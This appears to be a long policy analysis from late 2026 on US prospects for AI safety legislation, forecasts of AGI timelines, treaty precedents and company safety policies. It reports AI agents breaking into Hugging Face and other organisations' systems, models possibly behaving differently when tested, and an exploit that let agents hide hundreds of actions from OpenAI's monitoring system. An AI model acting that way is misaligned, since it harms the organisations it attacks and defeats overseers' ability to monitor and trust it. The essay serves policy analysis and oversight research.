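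There is little evidence that campaign money turned Congress against regulation in 2026. Money is probably more useful for blocking bills, because a bill needs the support of the House, the Senate and the president, and opponents have to win over only one of them. Wealthy donors have also been close to the president. Brockman gave $25 million to a super PAC aligned with Trump in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta started the discussions that led to the voluntary White House accord and circulated language that became part of it, according to Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The accord is good evidence that donors have access to Trump, but it doesn't show that money changed his mind, since donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

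Lobbying has a mixed record. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that removed a chip-export measure from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the campaign. A year later the company failed to keep similar measures out. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

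### Pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many Republicans see it as the main reason to pass a federal AI law. Most safety advocates and many Democrats fear that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 order cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws. But states can weaken their laws before a court decides. In May 2026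 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress is now divided over whether a federal law should be a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which lets states go further. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, a ceiling would extend that state's deadline to 15 days. A floor would leave the three-day deadline in place there and apply the 15-day deadline in states with weaker rules or none.

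The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would originally have stopped states from adding rules stricter than the federal ones on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Accounts differ on whether this limit would have been permanent or, as Roll Call reported, would have lasted three years. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead set federal minimums and let states go further. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

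Her decision makes sense in the House, where Democrats will soon be able to pass bills alone. In the Senate, it removes the main thing Democrats could offer Republicans in exchange for binding safety rules. But few Democrats would accept a permanent limit on state laws in return for weak federal rules. A compromise might override state laws only on subjects where the federal rule is at least as strict, or only for a limited time.

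### Committees

Many committees can claim jurisdiction over AI because it affects commerce, security, energy, labour and the courts. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work, and Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint panel with the House. Democrats who expect to lead existing committees worry that another one would complicate bills they have already started, and some incoming chairs have lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer, who defeated Van Hollen in the vote for Senate Democratic leader on December 1, hasn't taken a position.

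These disputes can delay a bill by months even when no one opposes its contents. Who chairs a committee could matter more than the committee structure, because the chair decides which bills get a vote in committee. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell as the expected chair of Senate Commerce. She wants independent testing and opposes letting a weak federal standard pre-empt state laws.

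### The president

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that the government already has great power over AI companies. His administration had demonstrated this in June by using export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models.

But a president can lift controls as easily as impose them, and the next one doesn't have to use them. The September accord has the same weakness, although its text leaves room for later legislation. Trump may also be more flexible than he sounds. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on November 20 he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). He has made no similar offer on AI safety.

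### The case against regulation

Many opponents of AI rules think the rules would do more harm than good, whoever lobbied for them. One argument is that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Vance warned as a senator that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition. Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the European Union's data protection law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half.

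Delay can also harm people in ways that are hard to see. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that after Congress made drug companies prove that their products work, the number of new drugs fell by more than half, and he estimated that patients lost more than they gained. If AI speeds up medical research, slowing AI could similarly cause deaths by delaying new treatments. On the financial side, the trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

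Opponents also doubt that Congress knows enough to write good rules. Senate staff are allowed to use three AI chat programs, but not the agents that most worry people, which can carry out tasks by themselves. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that legislators are writing rules for technology that many of them have never used (*As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, 2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejects the word "hoax", would let the industry design its own rules first and then have Congress write some of them into law.

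Supporters of regulation have good replies to some of these objections. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so most start-ups would be exempt. Senators can learn what they don't know about AI by trying the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which weakens the case for letting the companies set their own rules.

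The argument about delay is the hardest to answer because the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A bad drug harms the people who take it, but the disaster that safety advocates fear could kill everyone. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent should accept a long delay to reduce it, while someone who thinks it is close to zero will see mostly the lost cures and won't want a pause, however many voters do. This disagreement matters less for disclosure and audits, which delay development much less.

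### Congress in September 2026

ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports that on September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called on Congress to "act urgently." Two days later Johnson said the companies' fears were overstated. Several senators said Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day.

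Members of Congress had introduced or were drafting several AI bills, but none had enough support to pass. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. Three more Democrats introduced another bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

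Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a bill that would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies, not the government. He planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably until the new Congress met.

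On September 17, a group of 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a realistic chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026). Members left to campaign without passing a safety law.

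Conditions in September met only part of Kingdon's test. Officials were paying attention, but they had half a dozen unfinished proposals instead of a single finished one, and the people who decide what comes to a vote saw no reason to hurry.

### The midterms and the votes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They had 260 of the 435 House seats by December 3, their most since 1993, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two House seats in Louisiana go to runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favoured in both.

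The Democrats' House majority changes which bills get a vote, but AI bills will have to compete with other priorities for time. The party's plan for its first 100 days concentrates on living costs, healthcare and investigating the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

A House majority can pass a bill, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. With every member voting, the numbers from January are:

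| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Four senators are one in eleven Senate Republicans, and 11 are one in four. Thirty representatives are about one in six House Republicans. These counts hold only if no Democrat defects. Jeffries could lose 42 votes and still pass a bill, but each Democrat who votes no on an override means one more Republican is needed.

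A mild bill could get 60 votes in the Senate. Hawley has co-written a testing bill and Kennedy wants a kill switch, so Democrats might need to find only two more Republicans. They would then need Trump's signature, which he might give if he could present the bill as his own accord written into law. Trump would almost certainly veto a licensing system or the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence, and there is no sign that 11 Republican senators would support either. Some Democrats would probably vote against them too.

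Even so, the Senate has reached majorities of that size on AI. Its vote to protect state AI laws had more than enough support to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that senators voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance legislation that deals partly with data centers' effect on electricity bills. In both cases senators were defending something familiar, either their states' powers or their voters' electricity bills. Supporters of safety rules haven't yet made loss of control feel as immediate.

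Congress can make a veto harder by attaching a measure to a bill the president wants. The usual choice is the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century and includes a pay raise for the military. Trump vetoed it anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. But leaders of both parties and the relevant committees have to approve what goes in, so a ban would be harder to attach than a measure most of them already support.

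### Where things stood in early December

The three chip-export bills came closest to becoming law. They would slow China's access to computing power, but would not require any American company to test a model or stop training one.

House members from both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it. Its members plan to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, to work out quickly what happened and brief Congress. Quick briefings could help when accounts conflict, as they did in July, when rival explanations of the Hugging Face attack spread within days.

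Democrats had not chosen among their proposals. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, and Ted Lieu was still promoting his kill-switch bill. Ro Khanna, who had co-sponsored the Sanders-Casar bill, was reportedly planning another that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place. Cantwell and Mark Warner, another senior Democratic senator, each had a separate framework. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright and censorship. A bill aligned with that framework could pass without addressing the risks that prompted the September warnings.

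States may act before Congress. Democrats hold 30 governorships after the midterms, their first majority since 2011, and they took full control of six more state governments. A governor and legislature of the same party can pass a law without Trump's signature or 60 votes in the US Senate. States still have to expect a lawsuit from the Justice Department, and Colorado weakened its AI law before any court had ruled.

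## How long the process takes and how much time there is

Past laws and treaties give a fair idea of how long governments take to adopt a measure. Estimates of how much time they have range from a few months to several decades, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks planners should use the point of no return as their deadline, rather than the day somebody builds AGI or the day AI systems take control. In *The date of AI Takeover*, he defines the point of no return as the day when people who want to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it by much. That could be years before AI visibly runs anything.

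He gives three examples. A company might keep a superhuman AI safely confined without knowing how to make it safe to release, while rivals who can't be persuaded in time are about to release their own. Fairly weak AI systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down becomes politically impossible. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but make public debate so tribal that no government takes the danger seriously. In the last two cases, the Overton window closes before anyone builds AGI.

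One reader objected that there is a point of no return only for a particular way of intervening, and compared it to catching a falling ball in a net. A dropped ball gains about 9.8 metres per second every second, so a net that can stop it at up to 19.6 metres per second must catch it within about two seconds. A net that can stop it at twice that speed allows about four. Kokotajlo agreed that the date of the point of no return depends on who is acting and how much influence they have now.

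So each AI measure has its own deadline. A disclosure law has to come early enough for people to act on what companies disclose. An agreement that let governments shut down data centers could still work later, perhaps even after AGI, if the AI systems hadn't spread beyond those data centers. Stronger measures take longer to adopt, but their deadlines may also be later.

Recursive self-improvement could bring all of these deadlines forward, because each better model would speed up work on the next, and a year's progress might take weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) quotes Connor Leahy of ControlAI calling recursive self-improvement "the most likely candidate for the point of no return". It also reports that many in the industry expect that the first company to master it will get so far ahead that competitors can't catch up.

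Governments wouldn't keep up with faster AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not make this much faster. An AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but legislators would still have to decide whether they trusted the other side.

### How soon it could come

The newest evidence comes from METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. It studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause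 and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the trend.

Human researchers still run the process. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

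Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. In the published evidence, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate their gains or something other than their labour, such as computing power for experiments, is already limiting the research.

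The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply because of the report. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario of very rapid progress.

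Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. By that guess, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

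Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. They published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The forecast moved by years because of one partly redacted report on one company, so it could also move back.

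Forecasts from other groups are later.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
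| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a conversation test and several exams and learns a hard video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a harder conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

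The website Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers, and about 1,900 of them answered the 2032 question. Its harder definition includes a robot, which an AI wouldn't need to take over AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80 percent likely. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

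Metaculus and the institute collected their forecasts before METR's report, so they may be out of date. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But people who follow AI closely can also overreact to news. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is possible but less than 50 percent likely, and he worries that some people are treating the fastest scenario as the expected one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027. Lifland is more alarmed and fears that people might lose control of their future within 3 to 12 months.

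Mowshowitz advises equally against plans that need more time than this and plans that would fail if the crucial events came after 2027. If campaigners tell politicians that a catastrophe will happen by a certain date, politicians could stop listening to them when the date passes without one.

### The view that there are decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question whether any of these milestones is the deadline. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates invention (a new method or capability, such as a large language model), innovation (a product that uses it, such as a code editor) and diffusion (people and organisations adopting the product and adapting to it). Diffusion starts with a few people making simple apps and continues until organisations have reorganised their work. Because the gap between a capable model and a useful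 product is large, he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, as those of earlier technologies did.

If they are right, lawmakers will have time to respond with ordinary legislation as harms appear in one industry after another. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The disagreement is about whether AI has to be widely adopted before it becomes dangerous. Job losses mostly depend on adoption, because a hospital can't replace staff with software it hasn't bought. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need hospitals or banks to adopt them first. AI research is the clearest exception, since a company can use a model the same day it invents it, and Anthropic's researchers were using models that the company hadn't released. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect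 economic change to take decades, but a weaker reason to expect the point of no return to be decades away.

### Four delays

The time a measure needs, here called L, is the sum of four delays:

- until it is acceptable, meaning inside the Overton window;
- until a legislature or government enacts it;
- until it is in force, meaning that its duties apply and somebody can enforce them;
- until it changes behavior, meaning that developers train, test or release models differently because of it.

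Only the middle two delays have official dates. Nobody can say exactly when a measure became acceptable, and the last delay can be negative if companies adapt before they have to.

Even a measure that almost everyone accepts can take a long time to become policy. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, to stop anyone from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported a national policy on this screening in late November 2026, 16 months later.

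The main laws and bills on frontier models took this long:

| Measure | Proposed | Passed | Signed or vetoed | Duties apply | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | August 2024 | September 2024 (vetoed) | – | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
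| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The European Union took five years and four months to go from the first draft of its AI Act to having the power to fine a developer. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. Two of the five years came after the act passed, and that delay can grow. In July 2026, the EU postponed the act's separate rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review reported.

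California's SB 53 took only 12 months, but it was the milder successor to SB 1047, and legislators, companies and the governor had already learned from the fight over that vetoed bill what each would accept. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 23 months. New York took 22, including six in which the bill waited for the governor's signature. Both state laws mainly require disclosure, and one party controlled the government in each state. A binding federal law with stronger duties would probably take longer, so three years is a reasonable guess for L if nothing unusual happens.

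### Fast treaties and laws

Governments sometimes move much faster. John F. Kennedy announced new talks on a nuclear test ban in June 1963, and American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty after ten days in Moscow that July. Their governments signed it in August, and it entered into force in October. But the three countries had been negotiating since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous autumn. The negotiators also left out underground tests, because they had deadlocked over inspections for them. Each side could detect tests in the air, under water and in space from a distance.

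Leaders of at least some AI companies are now frightened, but there have not been years of negotiation over AI, and there is no agreed way to check compliance from a distance. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, told Fox News that the United States could verify the Soviet Union's promises, but that with China and AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). Sacks opposes a slowdown, so he has a reason to call verification impossible, but a quick treaty would still require an answer to his objection.

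The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, took longer. Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, countries approved its statute in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957. It offered members help with nuclear power, which they wanted, and demanded little at first, with strict inspections coming much later. A similar bargain for AI would be harder because most countries can already buy access to good models. An agency could still offer them a say in decisions that a few American and Chinese companies now make alone.

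Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987, 28 months after scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. The protocol took effect in January 1989. Governments had already signed a framework convention, a handful of companies made most of the gases, and the largest of them, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Only a few companies build frontier AI models too, but none has a substitute to sell, and a limit would restrict the product that OpenAI's and Anthropic's whole value depends on.

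New Zealand is the best example of a country passing a strong domestic law after a shock. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons on April 10 by 119 votes to 1, and the law took effect two days later. Parliament has a single chamber, the government and the main opposition party agreed, and the police already had a legal category for most of the weapons. The United States has none of these advantages on AI. Americans would also have to agree on what an AI disaster meant, while few people doubted what the Christchurch attack meant.

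Diplomats can also set themselves a deadline. In 2007, a group of countries gave up on a forum where any major power could block an agreement and started separate talks on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. They finished the treaty text in May 2008. Uppsala University (2026) credits this speed partly to a two-year deadline and partly to the group's commitment to a shared goal before negotiations began. However, the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier developers.

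By contrast, WHO member states first proposed a pandemic treaty in 2021, adopted the main text in May 2025 and left an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs for later. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* cites the treaty to argue that countries don't need to settle the details of AI rules first. It argues that the critical questions are whether a shared danger exists and whether governments can verify and enforce a deal.

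These cases are unusual, and most treaties take longer. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, written in 2023, lists the average time from the start of negotiations to signature for five types of agreement.

| Class of agreement | Average years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on strategic nuclear weapons | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
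| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% |
| Agreements among several countries since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| The same, on security and proposed by a great power | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but the author expects fear to speed things up and estimates four years for a US–China agreement on training AI, with a 90 percent chance that it takes between two and eight. That period begins only once leaders and the public in the relevant countries are alarmed enough to consider extreme measures. Even then, the author gives only a 40 percent chance that the two governments would negotiate seriously. They are still at an early stage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks this may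 be close to the most that current relations allow.

### The odds of arriving in time

A simple model puts the delays and the forecasts together. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in any given year if it hasn't come already, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If the median deadline is *m* years away, the chance that it is still ahead halves every *m* years. A measure that needs L years then arrives in time with probability

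P = 2^(−L/m)

The table gives P for delays of 1.5 years (an unusually fast law), 3 years (an ordinary law) and 4 years (a US–China agreement).

| Median deadline | L = 1.5 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 35% | 13% | 6% |
| 2 years | 59% | 35% | 25% |
| 6 years | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| 24 years | 96% | 92% | 89% |

The AI Futures forecast for AI that automates all white-collar work corresponds to a median of about one year until AGI, Metaculus's harder question to six years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts to 24. A reader who finds the AI Futures dates a little too early might use two years. Halving the delay from 3 years to 1.5 makes little difference with the experts' median, adding four percentage points to the chance that the process finishes before AGI arrives. With a median of two years, it adds 24 points.

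A law that Trump would veto would have to wait for the next president, unless Congress overrode him. The next president takes office in January 2029, about 2.1 years after early December 2026. Even if the law took effect that day, the probability that it would arrive in time is 23 percent if the median deadline is one year, 48 percent if it is two years and 78 percent if it is six.

The model is crude, and some of its faults change the results a good deal. It assumes the risk is the same every year, which is probably wrong. Someone who is sure the deadline will fall between one and three years from now, with every date equally likely, also has a median of two years. But under that person's assumptions, a delay of 1.5 years succeeds 75 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent in the model, and a delay of three years never succeeds.

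L is uncertain too. Suppose it is equally likely to be one year or five, for an average of three. With a median deadline of two years, the chance of success is then 44 percent, compared with 35 percent if L were exactly three years, because a one-year process raises the chance more than a five-year process lowers it. L and the deadline also depend on each other. Faster progress in AI brings the deadline closer, but it may also frighten politicians into acting sooner, in which case the figures for short deadlines are too low.

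Other faults make the figures too high. The figures leave out the chance that a measure never passes, and they rely on forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities, though the point of no return may come earlier.

The most effective way to cut L is to use existing powers, as the White House did in June 2026 with its export controls on Anthropic's models. Preparation can shorten the other delays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty and lists steps that governments could begin immediately, because the necessary safeguards take time to build.

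### When a measure moves the deadline

The formula uses a fixed deadline, but a measure that slows AI development also postpones the deadline. An early, weak measure could leave more time for a strong one later.

Suppose the median deadline is two years away at the current pace, and a strong measure needs three years. The measure then has a 35 percent chance of arriving in time. If a weaker measure takes effect after six months and halves the pace of development, developers make as much progress in three years as they would have made in 1.75 years at the old pace. The strong measure's chance rises to 55 percent. The acceleration that METR found lowers that chance, because if the pace doubles, developers make two years' worth of progress in one.

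But the weak measure may also delay the strong one. Politicians can say they have dealt with the problem, and public demand for more rules may fall, as Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts. In this example, the weak measure still helps if it delays the strong one by less than 2.5 years. If it slows development by only 10 percent, it does more harm than good once it delays the strong measure by more than about three months.

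Most measures that Congress could pass soon would slow development by less than 10 percent, and disclosure rules might not slow it at all, so these measures would add almost no time directly. They can still be worth passing if they shorten the later delays by creating an agency, training its staff or showing legislators what the companies' own tests find. For the incident channel between the United States and China, for example, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents. A national reporting law would not slow any company down, but without one the American government might have little to report through the channel.

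## What company promises and company pauses achieved

Companies can change their conduct much faster than Congress can pass a law. In 2026, leading AI developers paused some training, held back a model, let outside examiners into their offices and signed an accord with the president. But a company can also abandon a voluntary measure quickly, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is keeping its promises.

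### How a conditional promise works

Most leading AI companies have a frontier safety policy based on a conditional promise. For example, a company worried that its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon sets a capability threshold, such as giving a biology student real help with the hardest steps, and tests each new model against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security to prevent theft of the model. If a safeguard is missing, the company promises to stop training the model or not to release it.

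Promising to stop at a set threshold is attractive because people don't have to agree now on how dangerous future models will be. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away loses nothing by making the promise.

OpenAI and other leading companies made a set of voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and OpenAI then began drafting the policy that became its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

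Each step can fail. A company can leave a danger out of its thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and planned to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that OpenAI's new safety framework also dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

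Tests can mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

A safeguard can exist without working. In summer 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

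A company that promises to stop also decides whether to keep that promise, usually when it has the most to lose by stopping. It can also rewrite the promise.

### What happened to the promise to stop

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that pledge with a public roadmap of planned safeguards and regular risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

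Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company also said it couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

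Critics replied that the promise mattered most when competitors were close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. But if Anthropic's leaders already knew they wouldn't stop alone, the old promise would have misled legislators about how much protection it gave.

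TechRider.ro reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had released a similar one. If several companies adopt such a rule, the least cautious one can loosen the limits on all the others by releasing its model first.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had its first serious test in August 2026, when the company decided that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and confirmed on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model, but only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities. A conditional promise allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

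### The pauses of 2026

Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
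| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Apparently, customers' use of released models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | A halt to release alone doesn't stop internal use | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Training in lower-risk environments | Several weeks |

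OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these activities one at a time as it isolated them better, and it judged for itself when to resume.

The first pause also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of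 the activity it covers.

METR and Redwood did their review between July 21 and August 11. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21 or earlier, so their findings are weak evidence about the improved version. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

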